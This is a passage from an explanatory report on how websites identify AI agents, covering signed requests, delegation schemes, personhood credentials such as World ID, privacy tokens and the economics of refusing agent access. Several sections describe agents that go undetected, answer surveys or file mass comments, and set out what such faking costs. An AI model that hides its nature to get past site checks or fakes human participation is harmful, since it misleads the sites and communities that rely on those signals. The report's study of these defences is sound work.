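When the URL is on OpenAI's own domain, the hotel can reasonably conclude that OpenAI vouches for the key, since OpenAI controls what appears there. When the domain is unfamiliar, the hotel learns only that this visitor has the same identity as one that came last week. The hotel can still use that to keep a record of the visitor's behaviour or limit its requests. But a blocked operator can set up a new URL, and the draft isn't meant to prevent this. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

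The signature doesn't identify the customer either, because the draft forbids tying a signing key to a particular person. If an agency received fifty comments signed with the same company's key, it would know they had come through that company's agent, but not whether one person or fifty had asked for them.

The signature also doesn't show what the customer permitted. In one case the draft describes, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser run by someone else, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. Even if both signatures are valid, they don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice's own instructions were. The draft leaves delegation to other standards.

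One advantage of these limits is that a signature could reveal an agent in a student's college account without the loss of privacy Perplexity warned about.

Shops and banks often want to know more about the user. *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, November 5, 2026) argues that agents hide users from the sites they visit. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the complaint that sites bear the cost when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, or when an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the ads. Cloudflare has an interest in the problem because it sells tools to those sites, but disputed purchases are a real problem for a shop that never dealt with the buyer directly.

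One of the tools it announced that week uses a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one user's account with the agent's operator. A site can use this code to act against a single abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Such a code could also help an agency notice that one account had sent forty of the fifty comments, though one person might have several accounts.

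### Progress at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth on October 23, 2025. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers search crawlers, AI training crawlers and agents that act for users. It excludes verifying those users, rating bots' reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part.

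The charter called for the main specifications to be ready for final review by April 2026, but the group missed that date. According to Rijo, it adopted its first document only on September 1, and the protocol is still a draft that its editors can change.

Minutes of a meeting in Montréal, published by the IETF (2025), help explain the delay. Less than two weeks after the charter's approval, several participants objected to the proposed documents and asked what problem the group was trying to solve. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals to discuss that question, and one of them, David Schinazi, acknowledged they had perhaps "jumped the gun". Companies were already using the protocol by the time of the meeting.

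### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some of Google-Agent's requests, but calls this experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Meta's Muse began signing around October 12, 2026, about three weeks after Amazon blocked it. Meta did not announce the change, but DataDome, which sells bot detection, noticed it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that few of Muse's requests carried a signature.

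Amazon, which refuses other companies' shopping agents, also helps agents identify themselves. Bedrock AgentCore, its cloud service for running agents, signs their web traffic. It has so far used a single key for all of them, so a site can tell that an agent runs on AgentCore but not which customer built it. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures for sites on its network, and the hosting company Vercel and the shop platform Shopify support the protocol. A personal blog post, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Amazon's web firewall, which filters incoming traffic, has checked signatures since November 2025 and lets verified AI agents through by default. Sites that keep this default would therefore give those agents an advantage.

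Most of this concerns agents that run on a company's own servers. Requests from an agent in the customer's browser are harder to sign. A private key stored on her computer is easier to steal or copy, and if the company keeps the key on its servers, the browser has to get each request signed there. Cloudflare's paper treats such agents separately. They matter because the Ninth Circuit's decision on Comet gave developers a legal reason to contact shops from the customer's browser rather than from their own servers.

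### Other proposals and the questions they answer

Web Bot Auth settles only where a request came from. Researchers and companies have proposed other schemes to deal with responsibility, permission and payment.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the agent could use the ID to look up the system's safety certifications, for example, or whom to contact if something went wrong. If an AI travel agent booked the same room two hundred times, the hotel could report the particular session at fault. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most worthwhile for AI systems that spend money or contact real people. Deployers would have to issue the IDs and keep the information accurate.

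*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to verify what a user has permitted an agent to do. The scheme extends OAuth, the standard behind many of the limited access tokens that banks use. The agent carries proof of who its user is, proof of what it is, and a delegation token that links the two and states what the user allows. A hotel could then check that a particular customer had authorised a booking of up to $300. This would help the hotel in a dispute, but the customer would have to give up some privacy, and the token can't guarantee that the agent will book the weekend she meant.

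Payment networks can use signatures to help decide whether to trust an agent with a card. In October 2025 Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare on schemes that build on Web Bot Auth. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise an agent that Visa has approved and see whether it is there to browse or pay. The protocol is narrower than general delegation but could spread faster, because shops already depend on Visa to settle payment disputes.

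Permission manifests send information the other way, from the site to the agent. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (January 2026), Marro, Chan and colleagues proposed that sites publish a file like robots.txt that lists what agents may do and where they can find an API. For example, a hotel could allow agents to search but forbid them to post reviews. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with robots.txt, but the file would remove the excuse that an agent had no way to know the rules.

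The most ambitious commercial scheme is the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced it on October 6, 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Walmart, Stripe and Shopify among the other companies developing it.

An agent that visits a participating company first reads a file describing how to sign in and what the company offers. It can do some things as a guest, such as checking whether a product is in stock. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in and decides whether the agent may only read her information or also make changes. In October, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide, said that these were the only two levels of access and that finer limits were to come later.

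The company decides which actions to offer, from none to everything the customer could do herself. The Personal Agent Protocol's website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations once the guest has signed in, and takes bookings only with her approval. This is better than handing over a password, for the reasons banks give. But the protocol doesn't require a company to open its accounts to agents. Amazon could take part and keep refusing every purchase by an outside agent.

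Poppy reached version 1.0 within six weeks. According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one on each site it visits. According to the same post, the files at three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury followed version 0.4 on November 17, and an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use them. Signed approvals and payments tied to a customer's approval were planned but not yet available.

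| Scheme | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Did the sender hold a key published at this URL? | Who the user is and what she allowed |
| IDs for AI systems | Which running agent is this, and who can be held to account? | Whether the user approved the action |
| Authenticated delegation | Who authorised this agent, and to do what? | Whether the agent understood her |
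| Trusted Agent Protocol | Has Visa approved this agent to shop? | Anything other than shopping |
| Permission manifest | What does this site let agents do? | Whether an agent obeys |
| Personal Agent Protocol | How does a customer give her agent access to an account? | Whether the company offers any |

A site could combine several of these, for example using a signature to recognise the agent and a delegation token to check its permission. But a small hotel won't want to support half a dozen standards. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on November 23 that rival AI companies were working together on common protocols.

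### Whether honesty pays

An agent that identifies itself can get better service or be turned away. Perplexity evidently expected Amazon to turn Comet's agent away, so it left the agent unlabelled. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, described agents as "guilty by association" because so much automated traffic is abusive. It argued that agents would need special treatment to succeed, and that everyone's incentives were aligned because sites want the customers agents bring.

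A signature would help at Walmart by keeping the site's bot detection from blocking Muse by mistake. It wouldn't resolve the objections of Amazon, which would lose advertising revenue by admitting agents, or of a psychologist, who doesn't want an agent's answers even if the agent identifies itself.

Whether an agent benefits from identifying itself depends largely on the sites. Let *a* be the share of sites that admit the agent if it identifies itself, and *c* the share that would detect and block it if it didn't. The agent can use a share *a* of the sites if it identifies itself and 1 − *c* if it doesn't, so it benefits from identifying itself only if *a* + *c* is greater than 1. If a fifth of sites would block it when unidentified, more than four-fifths must admit it when identified. That threshold would be lower if sites gave identified agents faster service or if unidentified ones faced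 the threat of lawsuits.

The protocol also lets an operator decide site by site whether to sign its requests. An operator might sign requests to Walmart, where the signature helps, and leave others unsigned. Widespread support for signing therefore doesn't mean that sites opposed to agents will receive many signed requests.

In 2025, developers had little reason to make most agents disclose themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that most didn't disclose by default that they were AI, either to their users or to others they dealt with. The share that disclose may have risen since then, because Google and Meta have started signing traffic, though both still sign only part of it.

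### Detecting agents that don't sign

Most web requests carry no signature, and those from ordinary browsers almost never will. Meunier and Major warn that a site cannot infer from a missing signature whether the sender is automated or human. To catch undeclared agents, a site needs bot detection.

The survey experiments described earlier give the most useful error rates. Prolific's detector and Zhang and colleagues' typing test reliably caught unaided agents and flagged no humans by mistake, but neither trial included enough people to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%.

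Wrongly flagging even 1% of people would be a serious problem for a busy shop. Suppose it gets 100,000 visits, 1,000 of them from agents, and its test catches 90% of agents while wrongly flagging 1% of people. It would catch 900 agents and flag 990 people, so more than half of the visitors it turned away would be human. If agents made 10,000 of the visits, the same test would catch 9,000 agents and flag 900 people. Detection therefore becomes easier to justify as agents become more common, even if the test doesn't improve.

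The survey figures probably overstate how well detection would work on other sites. A survey respondent spends several minutes typing and choosing answers, which gives a test plenty to measure, while a shopper may click four times and leave. CJR found that sites couldn't distinguish OpenAI's Atlas from ordinary Chrome, though it was looking at requests for articles, which give a site even less behaviour to measure. A test based on typing may also misidentify a customer as software if she dictates her messages or pastes in her address.

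In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) concludes that they shouldn't depend on detecting agents. He recommends checking an agent's signature and permission when it presents them, and limiting important actions whether a person or an agent performs them. A service might cap spending, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send her a receipt and let her undo what was done in her name. A bank can use all of these measures, and they would have protected a Comet user from an expensive mistake about as well as a ban on Comet.

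Web Bot Auth doesn't help with surveys or coursework, which need a person's own answers. Cloudflare has argued that whether a visitor is a bot or a human is becoming less important than what the visitor intends, since there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". That view is sensible for crawling and shopping, but in a chemistry quiz it still matters whether the student answered the questions.

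### Who decides which agents are welcome

The sharpest criticism at the Montréal meeting was about power over the web. Daniel Gillmor asked participants to imagine a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks the prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Another participant, Samuel Schlesinger, found the example very compelling. Gillmor also feared that companies would keep fighting over bots anyway and that the protocol's main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

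Mark Nottingham, who had made the original case for the work, accepted that it risked centralisation, because a bot's reputation builds up over time and a new company's agent would start with none. Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was the right thing to measure, since sites mostly care how a bot behaves. She has a point for sites worried about heavy traffic, because a rate limit deals with that directly, but a shop with a disputed order needs to know whom to contact.

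The protocol requires no central authority. Any operator can publish a key, and any site can check it without a prior agreement. In practice, many sites leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, which requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified. Agent Community, a group that wants an open web for agents, accepts that signatures are a good idea but objects to Cloudflare acting as both "arbiter and on-ramp". If Cloudflare declined to register a small developer's agent, the agent could lose access to many sites whose owners had never considered the agent at all.

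Several proposals would reduce this dependence. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes one, a format published by Cloudflare and Amazon for registries that list where agents keep their keys. If independent groups published such lists, a site could choose whose judgement to trust, though most sites would probably use the list their provider offered.

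*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further, proposing a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a particular sender. A shop could then admit well-behaved bots without being able to single out the one from Consumer Reports. It could still refuse all bots, and somebody would have to decide which ones to approve. In its July 2026 agenda, the working group gave this proposal 40 minutes, as much time as the signature draft. Cloudflare is also working with browser makers on PACT, a system that uses private tokens to vouch for visitors. Search Engine Journal expects PACT to give Cloudflare more control over how agents reach the web.

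Gillmor's worry is easiest to answer while signing remains optional. Consumer Reports can leave its price-checking bot unsigned, and nothing in the draft justifies a shop treating the bot worse for that. But agents have little reason to identify themselves to an unwelcoming site unless it treats unidentified agents worse. If sites turn away visitors they can't identify, they will also turn away the Consumer Reports bot and some people who prefer to browse anonymously.

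## Personhood credentials: proving that a person stands behind an account

An agency can't tell from Web Bot Auth whether one person or fifty asked an agent to file fifty comments. A personhood credential could help. It proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one, and it lets a site limit each holder to one account. It can't prove that the holder wrote, or even read, a message sent from that account. World ID, the best-known system of this kind, reported nearly 18 million verified people in March 2026. Several countries have banned or restricted it.

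### What the 2024 proposal requires

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and elsewhere, sets out the idea. The researchers believed that AI could neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography, and they relied on both limits. Enrolment therefore includes some evidence from the physical world, such as a visit in person or a passport that somebody once had to collect. The cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve efficiently, so an issuer must be ready to replace its method if someone finds a way.

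The first requirement for personhood credentials is that an issuer gives each person at most one. The issuer checks for earlier enrolments, and the credential either expires or requires its holder to prove periodically that she still has it. The second requirement is that nobody can link a holder's uses of her credential. She has a different pseudonym on each site, and the sites and the issuer can't connect these pseudonyms even if they share their records.

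An issuer can check whether someone has already enrolled by relying on documents such as tax numbers, measuring part of the body such as the iris, or asking people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that she hasn't enrolled before, because two separate groups of friends could each vouch for her.

### From enrolment to a signature

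Suppose a woman wants to sign a petition on a site that accepts a credential from her state. She shows the issuer her ID card, and the issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with that card's number. Her phone then creates a pair of keys like those in Web Bot Auth. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. The issuer couldn't use the public key to track her, even if it recorded which one was hers, because she doesn't show the key to the sites she visits.

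When she signs, her phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the issuer's list. Only someone with such a key can produce a valid proof, and the site can't tell from the proof which key she used. If the list has a million keys, the site learns only that she is one of a million people.

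That alone wouldn't stop her from signing fifty times, since the site couldn't tell that the proofs came from the same person. Her phone therefore also sends a code called a nullifier:

*n* = *f*(*k*, *s*)

Here *k* is her private key and *s* is the name of the petition. The function *f* always gives the same result for the same *k* and *s*, but nobody can work backwards from *n* to *k*. The zero-knowledge proof covers this calculation too, so she can't make up a code. If she tries to sign again, the site receives the same *n* and rejects it. Another site uses a different *s* and gets a code that looks unrelated. Designers of digital cash used a similar method to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

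The choice of *s* affects her privacy. If the site used its own name as *s* for every petition, it could see that the same unnamed person had signed one about abortion and one about a bus route. Using each petition's name instead prevents this and still limits her to one signature per petition.

### A petition with 1,000 signers

Suppose 1,000 people support the petition, and each could open 50 accounts. The table shows how many signatures the site would count without credentials, with credentials from one issuer, and with credentials from three issuers that would each accept all 1,000 people.

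| Who signs as often as possible | No credential | One issuer | Three issuers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 of the 1,000 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| All 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Without credentials, the 20 cheats supply just over half of the 1,980 signatures. With one issuer they have no advantage, and with three they have little. A site could reduce that advantage further by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as the governments of two states that each enrol only their own residents.

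The credential doesn't affect how people come to sign. If 300 people read the petition, 400 followed a friend's link and signed without reading it, and 300 told their agents to sign anything in favour of cycle lanes, the site would still receive 1,000 valid proofs. This may not matter much for a petition, since people have always signed petitions they haven't read, but it matters more for a survey. Credentials would make it hard for one person to pose as the 52 respondents who could flip a close poll, but each real respondent could still let an agent answer for them.

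### Lending, selling and stealing credentials

The credential shows that a person exists and once enrolled, but not that she is taking part now. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone might hand a verified dating account to an AI agent to run a scam. They reply that a scammer with one profile does less harm than a scammer with hundreds. That is a good answer for fraud that depends on having many accounts, but it doesn't help a college whose student gives an agent her account.

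Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential open many accounts. People would verify themselves and pass the accounts to software, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots. Limiting each credential to one account makes this far more expensive. One worker can solve CAPTCHAs for the same site all day, and at the fraction of a cent each that Adler and colleagues cite, the 20 cheats could add 980 signatures for less than $10. Under the credential system, they would need 980 other people who had enrolled and not yet signed. If each wanted $5, the cheats would pay $4,900.

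The proposal also assumes that people will be reluctant to sell the only credential they can get. This is plausible once they need it for things they care about, but less so while few sites require it. The separate pseudonyms also weaken the argument, because a holder can keep her credential, sign in to a site she never uses, and sell only that account, losing almost nothing. Requiring a fresh proof from time to time would force the buyer to go back to her, though she might charge again.

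Someone whose credential is stolen, unlike someone who sells one, wants the issuer to cancel it. But an issuer that deliberately kept no record of who holds which credential can't tell which one to cancel. If it gave a replacement to anyone who reported a theft, a dishonest holder could report several thefts and collect several credentials. Backup codes help, and so does a short expiry date, because a stolen credential then soon stops working.

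### Telling the site about the agent

A holder can also delegate to an agent openly. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a right to delegate that is revocable by the user and limited in scope, with the agent representing the account holder rather than replacing her. A bank customer who gives an agent her password does not reliably meet any of these conditions.

Adler and colleagues propose that an agent could prove that a credential holder stands behind it. If one bidder sent five agents into an auction to discourage the seller with low offers, the site could tell that all five belonged to the same person without learning her name. It could also suspend her if the agents broke its rules. Checking whether agents belong to the same person is easier than deciding when two agents count as different, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests would depend on their models, operators and declared capabilities.

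A user has little reason to delegate openly on a site that forbids agents. Adler and colleagues concede that a site may struggle to detect an agent that takes over an account after a person has signed up. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, so a site that wants to exclude agents still needs bot detection.

### World ID in 2026

World, formerly Worldcoin, issues World ID. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. To enrol, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs her face and irises to check that she is human and hasn't enrolled before. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, said their paper didn't endorse World ID, and they didn't assess whether it met their requirements.

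World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now claims nearly 18 million across more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). That is a lot of people to bring to an Orb, but few sites could require a World ID without losing most of their users. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. By October its new app was available in more than 150 countries, but "Proof of Human", one of the app's three kinds of proof, still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). App downloads are therefore a poor measure of enrolment.

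World has reached agreements with Tinder and Zoom. Its Zoom product, a defence against deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), became generally available to business customers on October 18, 2026. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), the product compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the participant.

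This goes beyond a personhood credential because it connects the enrolled person to the face on the screen, so lending the credential to a colleague wouldn't work. But one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days, so someone could attend dozens of calls without being checked again.

World is offering to put Orbs in clients' offices. Its early partners include the investment firms Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, but Bain's cryptocurrency arm and Pantera had bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. World launched the Zoom product alongside a set of tools for banks. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, reports that World didn't name a bank that had started using them.

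In March 2026, World also released AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents (Snow 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). It was first available to developers, and World opened it to individuals in June. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, a user needs a verified World ID and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. A site can then confirm that the agent acts for a unique human. A restaurant could use this to stop one diner from reserving every table through ten agents, but the check wouldn't show whether the diner had looked at the booking.

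### Payments and iris data

Regulators have objected to how World recruited people and to the data it collected. World gave its token to people who enrolled. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court found that this had induced them to consent and ordered the project to delete their data. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on January 20, 2026 that the iris data had been deleted, according to Nairobi Law Monthly (2026). The Philippine regulator called the payments "undue influence" when it ordered World to stop in October 2025. Brazil's regulator had barred cryptocurrency rewards from January 25 of that year, according to ID Tech's *Brazil Bans World ID Crypto Program* (2025). Thailand ordered the deletion of 1.2 million scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*.

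Colombia also ordered World to shut down. World replied that the regulator's evaluation was incomplete and relied on outdated policies, according to Biometric Update.

The payments may also make the credential less reliable. Someone who enrolled only for the tokens has little use for a World ID and may be willing to sell it cheaply.

World can replace the payments more easily than the iris scans. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" in 2024. Tools for Humanity has since changed its system, and told Spain's data protection authority in January 2026 that users now keep their own biometric data and that its check for earlier enrolments makes the data anonymous once it leaves the Orb. It planned to reopen in Barcelona in February and offer benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens.

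In a formal warning, the Spanish authority reasoned that the code derived from a person's iris seemed to be biometric data, since the company uses it to check that the person hasn't registered before (AEPD, 2026). It also doubted that users fully controlled data they could reach only through the company's app. It found that the company's documents left open whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, which includes considering an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. PPC Land (2026) points out that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. World postponed the reopening, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

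The authority's first point would be hard for any biometric issuer to avoid. To give each person only one credential, the issuer has to recognise anyone who applies again, and data that makes this possible is difficult to call anonymous. Supporters can reply that the scheme doesn't need biometrics. Adler and colleagues suggest that a government could use the tax numbers it already issues, and they cite a similar credential that British Columbia issues.

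### One site vouching for a visitor to another

With Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a site that already recognizes a visitor vouches for her with a token, which she can use on other sites without revealing which site issued it. She needs neither an iris scan nor a passport. Tarre (2026) reports in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* that Cloudflare announced the project on June 22, 2026 with the companies behind Chrome, Firefox and Edge.

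Mozilla (2026), which makes Firefox, gives the example of a company that sells a VPN, a service that hides its customers' network addresses. Many sites block VPN users because they can't tell one from another. Under PACT, the VPN company would give a customer's browser a few tokens called endorsements. When she opened a news site, her browser would exchange one for a credential with a hidden counter. The site could raise the counter if she behaved well and lower it if she posted spam. It would learn only whether she was within its limit, not the counter's value or who had vouched for her.

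TechSpot describes a PACT token as proof that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one. Mozilla describes a more modest design, in which a subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing could each earn endorsements, so a person with all three could obtain several credentials. This design would slow down someone sending 10,000 messages, because each extra credential takes money or effort, but it couldn't guarantee that each person signs a petition only once.

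PACT isn't meant to keep agents out either. Cloudflare's Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, expect agents to present the tokens so that legitimate agents get in more easily. Mozilla adds that an agent carrying its user's credentials should get no more access than the user would, and that the user would remain accountable for the agent's behaviour.

The blogger rud.is (2026) warns that people will farm tokens and that the likely remedy is hardware attestation. Mozilla opposes attestation because it gives device makers control over who can use the web. The blogger also fears for visitors with no site to vouch for them, including users of alternative browsers and of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Mozilla answers that these people could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in, as they do now, but it also says that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably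 than people. A site that agrees has good reason to drop the CAPTCHA and require a login, which would leave anonymous visitors worse off.

In June, PACT was still a design without draft specifications. Its privacy creates an unsolved problem. A site can't see who vouched for a visitor, so it has to start everyone with the access it would give someone vouched for by the least reliable site it trusts.

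### Exclusion, issuer power and anonymity

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a credential that depends on one would exclude them. Adler and colleagues reply that there can be several kinds of issuer, that nearly everyone has an iris or fingerprint to enrol with, and that sites can keep their basic service open to people without a credential. They also want governments to use credentials in public comment processes. An agency could accept every comment and mark those that came with a credential, so that nobody is turned away.

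The mark could still hurt people who can't get one. Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy users verify their agents, unverified agents will look suspicious, even though verification is voluntary. Readers could draw the same conclusion about unmarked comments, and suspect a refugee of hiding something when she couldn't enrol because she had no papers. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that people might discount what unverified users write, but making the scheme optional doesn't prevent this.

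Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a corrupt issuer could create false ones for its own use. Sites would have trouble noticing the false ones, because the privacy that protects honest holders also makes all valid credentials look alike. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and a choice of issuers. Each extra issuer weakens the limit on accounts, as the petition shows, but they consider three accounts per person far less dangerous than a hundred. For most petitions and forums, a few extra accounts per person seem acceptable if that avoids depending on a single issuer.

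They reply that anonymity may suffer more without credentials. If sites can't tell people from software, they may demand passports, and governments may link everything people do online to their legal names. A credential reveals much less than a passport. But it protects a person's identity only when she uses the credential itself, so a site may still identify her from her browser, and a dishonest one could ask for a photo of her ID while pretending to renew her credential. People also have to trust this protection. Someone who wants to report her employer's safety violations may stay silent if a site asks her to prove she is a person, even if the cryptography would have kept her name secret.

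## When refusing access protects a channel, and when it does not

A site that knew each account belonged to one person would still have to decide whether to admit people's agents. Refusing them makes most sense for surveys and exams, where an agent's answers are worthless even if its user is real. The case for refusing them is weaker for public comments and weaker still for shopping. Offering a web form but no API is a poor way to keep agents out. By the rough estimate below, filing 20,000 comments through a form takes $20,000 worth of genuine supporters' time, while someone faking them with agents might pay $1,000.

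| Channel | What a message was taken to show | Barrier | Who bore the cost | Whether it held | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal comments | A real person's view, and roughly how many share it | No public comment API; CAPTCHA on the form | Advocacy groups and their supporters | Ended bulk filing by API; effect on agents unknown | Copying and pasting |
| Forms with a CAPTCHA | A person is at the keyboard | Puzzle | Disabled visitors above all | Not against the best models | Background scores, phone checks |
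| Paid surveys | One respondent's own answers | No API; attention checks | Researchers; people wrongly flagged | Attention checks failed; results vary widely by panel | Typing tests, identity checks |
| Online coursework | The student's own work | No API; student logins | Teachers; students who need remote courses | No | Supervised exams |
| Amazon purchases | The cardholder agrees to pay | Lawsuit, then technical blocks | Customers who want outside agents | Appeals court overturned the injunction; blocks stop some visits | Amazon's own agents |
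| Bank accounts | The customer authorised the action | Login blocks, contract terms | Customers who want outside agents | Partly | Limited tokens, mostly read-only |
| United bookings | The passenger agrees to pay and, at check-in, knows what she packed | Contract terms | Passengers who want agents | No figures yet | Agents with written permission |
| WhatsApp chatbots | Nothing about a person | Ban on rival assistants in the API | Rival developers and their users | Until regulators intervened | Paid access, then free access in Europe |

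The lack of an API alone did not reliably keep agents out in any of these cases. Survey panels and colleges were better at keeping them out when they added a typing test or a supervised room. Amazon, Meta and several banks refused other companies' agents or assistants while promoting their own.

### The argument for refusal

Platforms seldom explain how refusing software would protect a human-only channel. A good argument for it needs four premises:

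1. The channel is valuable because its messages take human effort, or because each person has one voice.
2. Agents remove that limit.
3. Refusing software raises costs for agents more than for people.
4. Legitimate users lose less than the channel gains.

A platform can have other good reasons to refuse access. A bank that blocks shared passwords is protecting its customers' money, and it doesn't matter to the bank how much effort a payment took.

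The idea that effort makes a message informative comes from the economist Michael Spence's work on signalling. Suppose commenting on a rule takes three minutes, which most people value at $1. A nurse who would pay $5 to be heard will comment, while a neighbour who would pay 20 cents won't. The agency can infer that being heard was worth at least $1 to each commenter. In general, people send a message only if its value to them, *b*, is greater than its cost, *c*. If an agent lowers *c* to 5 cents, the neighbour will comment too, and the agency can no longer tell the two apart.

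Public comments depend only partly on effort as a sign of how much people care, because the law requires agencies to answer arguments, not to measure the strength of public feeling. Surveys need one response per person, and both surveys and coursework require people to do the work themselves, which is a stricter condition than effort. Purchases don't depend on any of these conditions.

### What AI did to cover letters

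The best evidence on whether AI removes effort as a signal comes from job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job. Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined more than 5 million letters from before and after the launch and scored each by how closely its keywords matched the job post. Before the launch, workers whose letters matched more closely heard back from employers more often. That correlation fell by 52% after the launch. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) likewise concluded that tailored proposals signalled a worker's ability until language models disrupted the signal.

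OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole fall in the correlation. But the correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because employers couldn't tell them apart, so workers who still wrote every letter by hand lost some of the benefit too.

Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the site, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, so the market kept working, but newcomers with no past jobs lost one of their few ways to stand out.

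AI doesn't always hide effort. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting interview about his research, Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur the differences between applicants or make them clearer, depending on conditions. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer editing AI-drafted letters received more job offers. They may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, but readers may still be able to notice care in a letter that AI drafted.

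Writing faster also doesn't by itself let one person pose as many. A Freelancer.com worker who could produce a letter in a second still had a monthly limit on bids. Posing as many people is possible only where accounts are easy to open or, as with public comments, unnecessary. It was already possible in 2017, when the FCC received millions of fake comments produced without chatbots.

### The cost of filing 20,000 comments

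Arithmetic can partly show whether refusal burdens agents more than people. Suppose a campaign wants to file 20,000 comments, about the number of emails that reached the South Coast air district. GSA limited its comment API to 500 requests an hour, so submitting each comment separately with one key would have taken 40 hours, without anyone having to watch. While GSA was still testing the API, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *New Regulations.gov API* predicted that a few lines of code could replace days of human work.

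If 20,000 people each spend three minutes on the web form instead, that takes 1,000 hours in total, worth $20,000 at $20 an hour. If agents fill in the forms at 5 cents each, the total cost is $1,000.

Only the API's limit comes from documentation. Three minutes is an assumed time for someone who already has a text and a link to the right page, and $20 is an assumed value for an hour of her time. The result depends mostly on the five-cent price, which is about what Westwood's program cost per survey response. An agent that has to read screenshots and click through a form could cost more.

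| Assumed price per comment | Cost of 20,000 comments | Share of the $20,000 in people's time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 cent | $200 | 1% |
| 5 cents | $1,000 | 5% |
| 25 cents | $5,000 | 25% |
| $1.00 | $20,000 | 100% |
| $6.23 | $124,600 | 623% |

The last price is the cost of running the one agent that always escaped detection in Zhang and colleagues' survey tests. Without detection, the price could be far lower.

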